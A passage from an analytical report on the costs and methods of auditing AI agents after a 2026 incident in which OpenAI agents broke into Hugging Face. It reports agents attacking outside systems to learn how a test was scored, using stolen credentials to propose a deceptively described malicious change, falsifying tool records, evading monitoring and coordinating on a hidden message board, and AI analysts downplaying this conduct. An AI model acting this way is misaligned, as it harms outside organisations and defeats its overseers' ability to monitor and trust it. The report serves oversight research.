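The agents first took over a machine that a customer of a cloud company had rented, then attacked Hugging Face from there rather than directly from OpenAI's computers. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's engineers copied some of the agents' logs from that machine and used them to build a timeline. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the timeline covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. The engineers matched these actions with their own server records and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline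 of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of the actions took place on July 11, an average of more than five a minute.

Without the copied logs, Hugging Face would have had to infer many of the commands from their effects, as the Honeynet contestants did. Having the logs also let it give much of the work to AI agents, which put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but doesn't say how many hours or how it estimated the usual time. The claim is plausible, since a person who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours. The agents' work was only part of the investigation, though. On July 16, the company was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data, and the full timeline appeared 11 days later.

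Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

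Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but OpenAI could switch them off for the investigators. The victim of an attack can't count on having the filters removed. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which costs money even if no incident ever happens.

In SANS's *SEC536*, the security specialist Rob T. Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies rather than trying to explain everything it found. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. Pieces of benchmark code were scattered across the company's systems, and the responders couldn't distinguish them from real tools for hiding an intruder. Lee argues that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an agent may partly have imagined. That makes sense for a company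 that needs safe servers quickly, but as with the Honeynet server, rebuilding a machine doesn't explain what happened on it.

The agents' motives were also hard to infer from the recovered actions. Hugging Face believed that "the agent" wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, counted about 700 attackers and found that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, so protecting the solutions better would not have removed their reason to attack. Casey Newton, who had repeated the earlier explanation in several articles, corrected it in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

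### Matching the evidence of two companies

Hugging Face's logs did not show whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing connected the activity with Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the connection emerged on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account with another company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

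By then, the attack had been over for a week. The two companies had to work together to confirm the connection, and they could do so only because the same names and credentials appeared in both sets of records.

OpenAI's reconstruction covers a longer period than the others. It begins in May, when an agent in training left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and ends in July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company found that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. It hired outside advisers to check its main findings, but it has not published what any of this work cost.

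### Seventy per cent of the evidence was missing

The outside investigation was supposed to last two days. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29 and started with about 80 traces and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further traces and a much fuller copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day.

OpenAI had assembled these 285 or so traces by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. The board was a separate record of the same activity, so the investigators used it to check how much the search had missed. During their second visit, on August 5 and 6, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three of those in the traces.

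That sample was too small for a firm conclusion, because if three out of 15 messages have a known writer, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then searched more carefully and found the writers of six of the 15. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. After allowing for writers its search had missed, OpenAI concluded that the traces contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

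The investigators had already asked for broader data on August 3, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting more would have taken substantial extra time. After the second visit, it changed course and supplied 1,196 more traces for the third, on August 15 and 16. It used a simple rule that the investigators could check, which was to include every ExploitGym trace from July 7 to 13, from either of the two models involved, that contained the message board's name. This brought the total to about 1,300.

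The fuller data set changed some of the findings. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Because their earlier data was incomplete, they had to redo most of their analysis.

When Wijk and colleagues repeated their test on the final set, an AI agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. It found a likely source for another six and none for the last one. They conclude that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The traces contain only a little over 90% of that activity, because some end too early and others lost a section when an agent's machine was reset to an earlier state.

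### Putting the events in order

The investigators had to sort through a copy of the board that contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents started their messages with "zz", so the investigators could narrow the search to 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembling the fragments produced about 6,000 files, and there were also some 63,000 ordinary messages. The investigators decoded about 4,500 of the files and inspected far fewer.

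The investigators also had to work out when each action happened. The traces gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer. They estimated the times in between by spacing the messages evenly. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and then, 40 messages later, that it was 14:20, they would put the tenth message at 14:05.

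The method was tested by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, where estimating is easy. Errors may be much larger near the beginning or end of a trace. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

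An error of 12 seconds hardly matters in a history of a five-day incident, but it could matter if two agents posted the same idea within seconds of each other and the auditor wanted to know which had it first. Agents can also read a message long after another agent posts it, so the order of events alone doesn't show which agent influenced which.

To reconstruct the attack, the investigators matched messages with their writers and readers. They had a model go through every stretch of every trace and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. The agents had signed most messages with names they chose for themselves, which made the matching easier. The investigators therefore didn't have to compare every pair of traces.

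The model identified about 110,000 different messages, far more than the 70,000 or so on the board. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the extra messages were mostly ones that agents had tried and failed to post. They used the model's collection to see what agents were working on at different times, but took the total from the board itself.

### Twelve sweeps

To find out how the agents had behaved, the investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of traces. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, looked for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, deceiving humans or helping other agents in a way that hurt the agent's own task. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, consulted some of the traces and wrote a report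 for the investigators.

One sweep looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. It found between three and six that had briefly considered it, and none that had done it. Such a result depends on the model detecting every case, and the sweeps did miss things. For example, the sweep for other communication channels missed one that a sweep for deleted messages found.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 in credits, or about $308 per trace. OpenAI did not let them publish the traces' exact lengths. If the 1,300 traces averaged 5 million tokens each, they contained 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly 4.9 billion words. A speed reader would have needed about 81,000 hours to skim them once, or about 40 years of full-time work.

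Twelve sweeps over the same traces come to 78 billion tokens. The time this takes depends on the rate limit, which is the number of tokens per minute the provider lets a customer process. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit twice.

| Visit | Rate limit, tokens per minute | Minimum time for 78 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | 40 million | 32.5 hours |
| August 5–6 | 180 million | 7.2 hours |
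| August 15–16 | 400 million | 3.25 hours |

The investigators did not receive the full set of traces until their third visit, which lasted two days. At the first limit, running the sweeps day and night would have taken most of that visit, and the investigators could not have begun the follow-up work until late on the second day. An outside auditor may therefore need special access to computing capacity, in addition to money.

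The credits also suggest that 5 million tokens per trace is not too low an estimate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current price of $8 per million tokens, reading 78 billion tokens would cost $624,000, more than the investigators spent in total. Either they paid less per token for GPT-5.6 Sol, or the average trace was shorter, in which case the sweeps took less time than the table shows.

Labour probably cost much less than the credits. If the three investigators worked 12 hours a day on site, they worked 216 hours in total. At $300 an hour, the consulting rate that the Honeynet organisers used, their time would have cost about $65,000, or one-sixth of the value of the credits. Writing and revising the report off site may have doubled the labour cost. In the lawsuits that RAND studied, by contrast, most of the money was spent on human review.

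The time people had for reading still limited what the investigation could find out, and more credits would not have helped with that. The AI agents doing the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages, and reading a thousand pages at two minutes each takes 33 hours, without checking anything. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, which covered the joint projects of the agents under investigation, the structure of their teams and their efforts to evade security monitoring.

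### Mistakes by the AI analysts

The investigators checked as much of the AI agents' work as they could, but checking was slow. A message from the board or a line of an agent's reasoning often made no sense without the surrounding context, and the analysts' reports were hard to follow and tended to obscure the most important findings.

Some of the mistakes they caught were serious. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. A third, told to look for anything interesting, found real examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims were wrong.

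The AI analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

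A second reviewer adds little if it has the same bias as the first. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them and were not confident they would have noticed.

The investigators also could not assume the traces were accurate. Agents had falsified some of the tool records in about 7% of them, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

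These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from the board and needs little interpretation. The action behind a message is also easy to verify once someone has found it. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgment of what counts as taking part. Claims about why agents joined depend on which passages a model chose to show the investigators. The investigators also read some random passages but could not read whole traces.

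Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but no human team could have done the work in the time available. They are less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

Investigators could not rerun the incident under changed conditions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model afterward. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had broken into another company, but it left the agents' stated reasons for joining the attack untested.

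### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions to answer, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test itself. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The list omitted several of METR's other proposed questions, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

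Critics have objected most to the end date. In the days after it, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research infrastructure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, and Platformer complains that OpenAI says very little about it. OpenAI does describe the main steps and says they played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. No outside investigator has published an account confirming this.

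The end date also weakened a finding about the period the investigators did cover. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained the access needed to change or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents did so, since they had little reason to, but the investigators had no traces from those days and could not check.

The investigators also saw only one trace from before July 6, although the agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing important was missing between May and July 6. Their account therefore explains how the agents cooperated during the attack much better than it explains how they started cooperating.

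OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the version the investigators wrote for the company had more than 100. The report paraphrases some of the others. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had withheld anything important. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. One of the passages it removed was about how the main model had been trained and used.

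METR took no payment but accepted the credits for free. Its staff admit they considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". They also note that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data than it had at first.

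As Platformer notes, no law required OpenAI to publish this much, and the investigators would have learned nothing without its cooperation. But an investigation that depends on a company's cooperation can answer only the questions that the company agrees to. If the original two-day plan had stood, the public would have received an account based on about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators would have disclosed that their data might be incomplete, but they didn't measure how much was missing until their second visit.

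### Why nobody can calculate the audit ratio

The $400,000 is the best public figure for the cost of auditing a large group of agents, but it can't be used to calculate an audit ratio because OpenAI has not published what the agents cost to run. The company withheld the length of the traces and the agents' budgets as trade secrets. The running cost can't be estimated from a list price because the main model was never for sale.

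Estimates of the average cost per run vary too much to show whether the runs cost more than the credits for the investigation. At $100 per run, the 1,300 runs would have cost $130,000, and the credits about three times as much. At $3,000 per run, the runs would have cost $3.9 million, and the credits about 10% of that. Both averages are possible for agents that worked for days, used large amounts of text and had widely varying budgets.

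Even if the run cost were published, the ratio of audit cost to run cost would depend on which runs are counted. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the test involved tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 found the message board. Counting every agent in the test could make the ratio more than ten times lower than counting only those whose traces the investigators read.

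The audit cost is also incomplete. It leaves out the work of Hugging Face, OpenAI, their advisers and the maker of the package server, which helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws the agents had used. It also excludes the time other people need to understand the results. Dwarkesh Patel spent three days on the two reports of August 26, which run to 129 pages, before writing a summary in plain English.

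In the Honeynet contest, contestants spent 96 working hours for every hour of the intrusion. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 108 hours by the company's timeline. If the outside investigators worked 216 hours on site, they spent two hours for every hour of the attack, even though hundreds of agents had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the investigators had traces, chains of thought and AI models that could read them, which the contestants lacked, and did not have to recover the evidence themselves. The investigators also stopped with much of the analysis unread.

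The investigation doesn't establish how audit costs grow either, although its second and third visits allow a rough comparison. Each lasted two days. On the second visit, the investigators worked with about 285 traces and developed eight sweeps. On the third, they ran twelve sweeps on about 1,300 traces, which was 4.6 times as many traces and perhaps seven times as much text. But by then they already had most of their methods, and OpenAI had more than doubled their rate limit. They also had less time to read the results for each trace, so they did not audit the larger set as deeply.

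## What does it take to search everything an organisation's agents did?

About 100 people helped work out how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they found evidence of other incidents along the way. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that company lawyers discouraged the investigators from widening the inquiry to include those incidents. OpenAI denies this and has since begun a much larger search for anything else its agents did.

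An investigator of a known incident can follow a lead such as a stolen credential or a message board. Someone looking for unknown incidents has no such lead and may have to search every run.

### OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes

By late September, OpenAI was working back through its training and testing logs one month at a time. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the logs come to about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and that the search uses about 7,000 Nvidia AI chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. A broad search picks out possible cases, AI models narrow them down in three passes, and human investigators review what remains.

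The daily cost is about $3 per chip per hour, so it probably covers the computing and not the people. Even so, each day costs more than the $400,000 in credits that the outside investigators of the July attack used in total. OpenAI said on September 30 that the review had been running for a month. If the review continued at the same pace until early December, it has cost over $45 million.

OpenAI estimates that a person would need about 66 million years to read 50 petabytes of plain text, which is right for someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping. For an AI model, that much text is about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Reading it once would cost $1.25 billion at 10 cents per million tokens, the price of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. That is nearly seven years of the review's daily spending. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but the cost is so far above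 the review's spending that the broad search probably relies on a cheaper method, such as searching for particular addresses or commands. The logs may also contain a lot of repetition if they store each agent's full input at every step.

The number of incidents found depends on what one counts. One person briefed on the review told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI sends a notice when an agent bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or disrupted its services, which doesn't necessarily mean that the agent saw private data. Manach (2026), in *Agents IA*, puts the number of problem incidents in the "tens of thousands", including Anthropic's cases and those found by outside researchers. The July attack could count as one incident or as 700 attackers, so totals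 from different companies are comparable only if the companies count in the same way.

After a month of searching, OpenAI had found no other break-in on the scale of the Hugging Face one, but it expected more cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in mid-October that the company had rated two of the new incidents "critical" and had taken months to discover them.

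Finding an incident can take much longer than reviewing it. In June, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to several Australian government websites, in one case while researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI found the activity at four agencies in mid-August and notified them between September 10 and 24. It didn't find another June case, involving a New South Wales website with unpublished bushfire data, until September 29, about three months after it happened. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian, OpenAI then took 48 hours to review the case before telling the state government.

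### Reviews at other organisations

The Hugging Face attack prompted other developers to search their own records. Seetharaman and colleagues report that Google and Meta have since said they found similar behaviour by their own agents. Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack. By July 24, according to a timeline by the blogger onyxdigital, Anthropic had found six runs in which agents had affected three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed.

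| Review | What it covered | Time taken | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, company-wide | About 50 petabytes of logs | Months, by its own estimate | Over 100 organisations notified by September 26 |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation | Reasoning, actions and outputs; number of runs not stated | Published within six weeks of the discovery | Rising rates of probing and unauthorised messages |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations | First finds within about a day | Three incidents in six runs |
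| METR | Its own evaluations; number of runs not stated | Not stated | No evidence of attacks on third parties |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 runs | Public eight days after the last run | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs |

METR (2026) calls its review an "initial scan" and doesn't describe the method. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the scan covered many runs and could detect an attack, and readers can't judge either from METR's statement.

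The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute says in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm. If the 122 runs were a random sample of such tests, the true rate would probably be between 4% and 15%. But they came from only two hacking challenges, with the models' safety filters off, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

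In its other review, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI ran its chain-of-thought monitors over old training and evaluation runs. These monitors are models that read an agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. During one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings, tested the limits of their tools and exchanged unauthorised messages.

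That review measured how common a behaviour was and whether it was increasing, which an auditor can learn from a sample. But OpenAI had to find every case to decide which organisations to notify, so a sample wouldn't have been enough.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000 and an auditor reads runs chosen at random. Each run has a 99.9% chance of not containing the behaviour, so the chance that *n* runs all lack it is 0.999^*n*. This falls below 5% at 2,995 runs. For any rate *p*, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

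*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The formula doesn't include the total number of runs, so a sample of 2,995 is enough whether the agents carried out 100,000 runs or 10 million.

Measuring how often agents misbehave takes a larger sample than finding one example. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, an auditor needs about 9,500 runs, though again this number hardly depends on the total number of runs. The sample has to cover the whole period. OpenAI's agents misbehaved more as training went on, so a sample from only the first week would have given too low a rate.

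If the auditor reads 2,995 runs and finds nothing, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Ten million runs could still include nearly 10,000 cases.

Ruling out rarer behaviour takes far more reading. At a rate of one in a million, the formula gives about 3 million runs. If the organisation has 10 million runs, ten of them contain the behaviour, and the auditor needs to read 2.6 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. (The formula gives a slightly higher number because it assumes the auditor could read the same run twice.) If only one of the 10 million runs contains the behaviour, the auditor has to read 9.5 million for the same chance.

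How the cost grows with the number of runs therefore depends on what the organisation wants to rule out. Checking that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes the same sample size however many runs there are, so the growth exponent is 0. Checking that there were fewer than ten bad runs in total requires reading about 260,000 runs out of 1 million, or 2.6 million out of 10 million, so the exponent is 1. For break-ins, the total matters more than the rate, because a break-in does the same damage however many other runs there were.

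### What a full search costs

Suppose the shop's refund agent has handled 10 million requests at 50 cents each, or $5 million in total. Each trace contains 30,000 tokens. An AI model reads the traces and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. An employee needs 15 minutes to check each flagged trace.

| | Random sample | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,995 | 10 million |
| Text to read | 90 million tokens | 300 billion tokens |
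| Reading with Claude Fable 5.2 | $720 | $2.4 million |
| Reading with Claude Haiku 5.5 | $9 | $30,000 |
| False alarms | 3 | 10,000 |
| Time to check them | 45 minutes | 2,500 hours |
| Cost of checking at $60 an hour | $45 | $150,000 |

With ten times as many runs, every figure for the full search would be ten times higher, while the sample would cost the same. The full search still costs less than the shop paid for the runs, at about half that amount with Fable 5.2 and less than 4% of it with Haiku 5.5. The Haiku figure assumes that Haiku raises no more false alarms than Fable, and most of it pays for the employee's time.

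If only ten runs are bad and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the employee dismisses about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. After dismissing several hundred in a row, they could easily dismiss a real case too.

METR had a similar problem with a human intruder, who stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The theft didn't stand out because METR's staff were accustomed to heavy use and many meaningless error messages. METR has since added spending alerts and tried to eliminate false alarms.

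### When the reader misses cases

The sample sizes above are large enough only if the reader recognises every bad run it sees. If it recognises only half, a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 is as hard to find as one that occurs in one in 2,000, so the sample has to double.

| Share of bad runs the reader recognises | Sample for a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Sample for a rate of 1 in a million |
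|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 77% | 3,890 | 3.9 million |
| 50% | 5,990 | 6.0 million |
| 25% | 11,982 | 12.0 million |

The second row uses the average recall of the computer-assisted document reviews at TREC. The last figure is higher than the shop's total of 10 million runs. If ten of those runs are bad and the reader recognises a quarter of bad runs, reading all of them gives it only a 94% chance of catching at least one.

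A larger sample helps only if the misses are random. A model that doesn't classify a certain kind of behaviour as a problem may miss every example of it, however many runs it checks. After the July attack, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to detect more of what the agents had done there. This should help the monitors find similar behaviour in old logs, but it may not help much with behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

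An organisation can estimate how many cases its search missed by checking how many of the cases found by outsiders it had also found. Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, uncovered many of the incidents. For example, the research group Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had got past the anti-bot controls of an Australian health agency. Suppose outsiders find 20 cases on their own, and the company's search had already found 15 of them. The search then probably finds about 75% of cases, so if it has found 60 in total, there are likely to be about 80.

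The estimate is probably too optimistic, because a case that is easy for outsiders to spot may also be easy for the company. Outsiders also can't see what agents did inside the company's own systems.

### Filtering in several stages

OpenAI's three AI passes reduce the number of false alarms that reach a person, but each pass can also discard real cases. Suppose 100 of the 10 million runs are bad. Suppose also that the broad search flags 1% of the harmless runs, each later pass removes 90% of the harmless runs still flagged, and every stage keeps 95% of the bad runs.

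| After | Harmless runs left | Bad runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 100,000 | 95 |
| First AI pass | 10,000 | 90 |
| Second AI pass | 1,000 | 86 |
| Third AI pass | 100 | 81 |

People then have to check 181 runs, which takes about 45 hours at 15 minutes each. Without the AI passes, checking would take 25,000 hours. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a second model with the same weaknesses as the first will wrongly flag many of the same harmless runs.

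The filter wrongly rejects 19 bad runs, which are very hard to find again because they are scattered among nearly 10 million rejected runs. An auditor who sampled the rejected runs at random would have to read about 1.5 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 19. It takes less work to mix known bad runs into the logs beforehand and count how many pass every stage. But this measures only how well the filter finds behaviour that somebody already knows about, and the planted runs may be easier to recognise than real ones.

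A filter that judges each run separately can also miss harm that several agents cause together.

### Searching the same logs again

OpenAI sorts its cases into five groups: bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting commands or database queries, accessing the internals of running software, and posting spam. If the company finds a sixth kind of behaviour during the search, it has to decide whether to recheck the months it has already searched.

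Searching old logs again for each new kind of misbehaviour can make the cost of searching grow faster than the agents' activity. Suppose an organisation's agents do the same amount of work every month, and each month somebody discovers a new kind of misbehaviour and searches all the logs so far for it. They search one month of logs in the first month, two in the second, and so on, for a total of 78 months' worth after one year and 300 after two. During the second year, the agents' total work doubles but the total cost of searching nearly quadruples, so the cost grows with activity raised to a power close to 2.

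Checking for several new behaviours in one pass lowers the cost but not the exponent. The organisation can bring the exponent back to about 1 by limiting how far back it searches. With a limit of six months, two years of searches would cover 129 months of logs in total instead of 300, and each further year would add 72.

A limit also leaves older incidents out of the search, and deleting the logs makes it impossible to search for them later. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it could not have discovered in late September what its agents had done to the New South Wales website in June.

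## How far can summaries and AI investigators cut the cost?

People still have to read and check the results, whatever method an organisation uses to search its traces. AI models can reduce this work by condensing the traces into summaries short enough for a person to read, or by investigating the traces and reporting what they find.

### Summaries of summaries

Suppose investigators have 1,300 traces of 5 million tokens each, as assumed earlier for the July 2026 attack. One person reading at an ordinary 250 words a minute would take about 160 working years to finish all 6.5 billion tokens.

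In layered summarisation, a model reads the traces in short stretches and summarises each one. It then summarises batches of those summaries, and so on until the result is short enough for a person to read. If the model turns every 50,000 tokens into 1,000, three layers are enough.

| Layer | Tokens read | Summaries written | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stretches of a trace | 6.5 billion | 130,000 | 130 million |
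| 2. Summaries from the same trace | 130 million | 2,600 | 2.6 million |
| 3. Summaries from 25 traces at a time | 2.6 million | 52 | 52,000 |

The last 52,000 tokens are about 39,000 words, which a person can read in under three hours.

The upper layers add very little to the cost. If there are *N* tokens and each layer keeps a fraction *r* of them, the model reads

*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + ... ≈ *N* / (1 − *r*)

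With *r* at 0.02, this is 2% more than reading everything once. Writing the summaries adds another 10%, because each token written costs five times as much as a token read. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the whole process would cost about $58,000.

The cost of summarising would grow in proportion to the number of traces (an exponent of 1). The person's reading time need not grow, because one more layer of summaries is enough for fifty times as much text.

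### What the layers lose

If each layer keeps 90% of the important events, only 73% remain after three layers and 66% after four. If an explanation depends on three separate events, all three would remain after three layers only 39% of the time, assuming the losses are independent.

The final text has room for about 30 words per trace, which is enough to describe what an agent was working on but probably not to mention a single unusual command among thousands.

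A model that summarises traces will tend to drop whatever looks routine. If an agent reads a configuration file that contains a password and uses the password forty stretches later, the summary of the first stretch will probably leave out the file, because nothing in that stretch shows that it matters. Asking the model to list every password would solve this particular problem, but each question that nobody thought of beforehand needs another pass over the full traces.

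Longer summaries would lose less at each layer but require more layers. If each layer kept 20% of the text, seven layers would leave about 83,000 tokens, or four hours of reading. Each of the seven would have to keep nearly 96% of the important events to match the 73% that survive three layers of shorter summaries. The process would also cost more than twice as much, because the model would write far more.

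A cheaper improvement is to have each summary give the location of the passages it relies on. A reader who notices something odd can then open the original text instead of trusting three layers of summaries.

### Searching and grouping traces

Investigators who already have a question can skip the general summary. Docent, a tool from Transluce, has a model answer that question for each trace, then groups the answers. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of asking whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist, then sorting the cases by cause.

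The groups can be too broad to be useful, so the tool can divide them further. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a model identifies the main failures in each trace, sorts them into categories and keeps splitting the categories until a developer could act on each one. According to *Search and Clustering*, Transluce no longer recommends its original search page as the main way to work and now advises users to let a coding agent plan the searches.

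Grouping helps most when the same behaviour occurs many times. If 1,000 findings fall into 20 groups, an investigator can read a few examples from each. A behaviour that occurred only once may end up in the wrong group, and the investigator may never see it.

UK AISI recommends reading at least a few traces by hand before using models to query the rest. The reader can choose them by length or by whether the agent passed its task. Reading a few by hand takes little time and makes it easier to notice when a model has misread the format or the task.

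### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Failure attribution is a harder test of an AI investigator, because the investigator has to name the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs, to test this. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

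When GPT-4o read each log in one go, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the right step, which had the model judge the log one step at a time, succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method almost always failed to find the right step.

Results have since improved a lot. The table shows how often each method found the right step without being given the correct answer to the agents' task.

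| Method | Date | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2025 | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 2025 | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 2025 | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | August 2026 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | August 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| SOAP, with a 9-billion-parameter model | October 2026 | 47.6% | 34.5% |

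Random guessing does well in the first column because those logs have at most ten steps. Both August results come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which runs the log through a small model and examines the numbers the model computes internally for each step, without asking any model for an answer. SOAP gives high scores to steps that fit the usual patterns poorly. Later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they build on it, so SOAP passes part of their scores back to the earlier steps they depend on.

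Its lead on the hand-built system is uncertain because the test was small. The researchers used half the logs to set up the method and the other half to test it, so 34.5% means about 10 of 29 logs.

Finding the approximate location of a mistake may be good enough if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that picked a step within five of the mistake in 72.8% of cases. The person then has to read only 11 steps (the chosen step and five on either side), though in the other cases those steps won't contain the mistake.

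### What the scores measure

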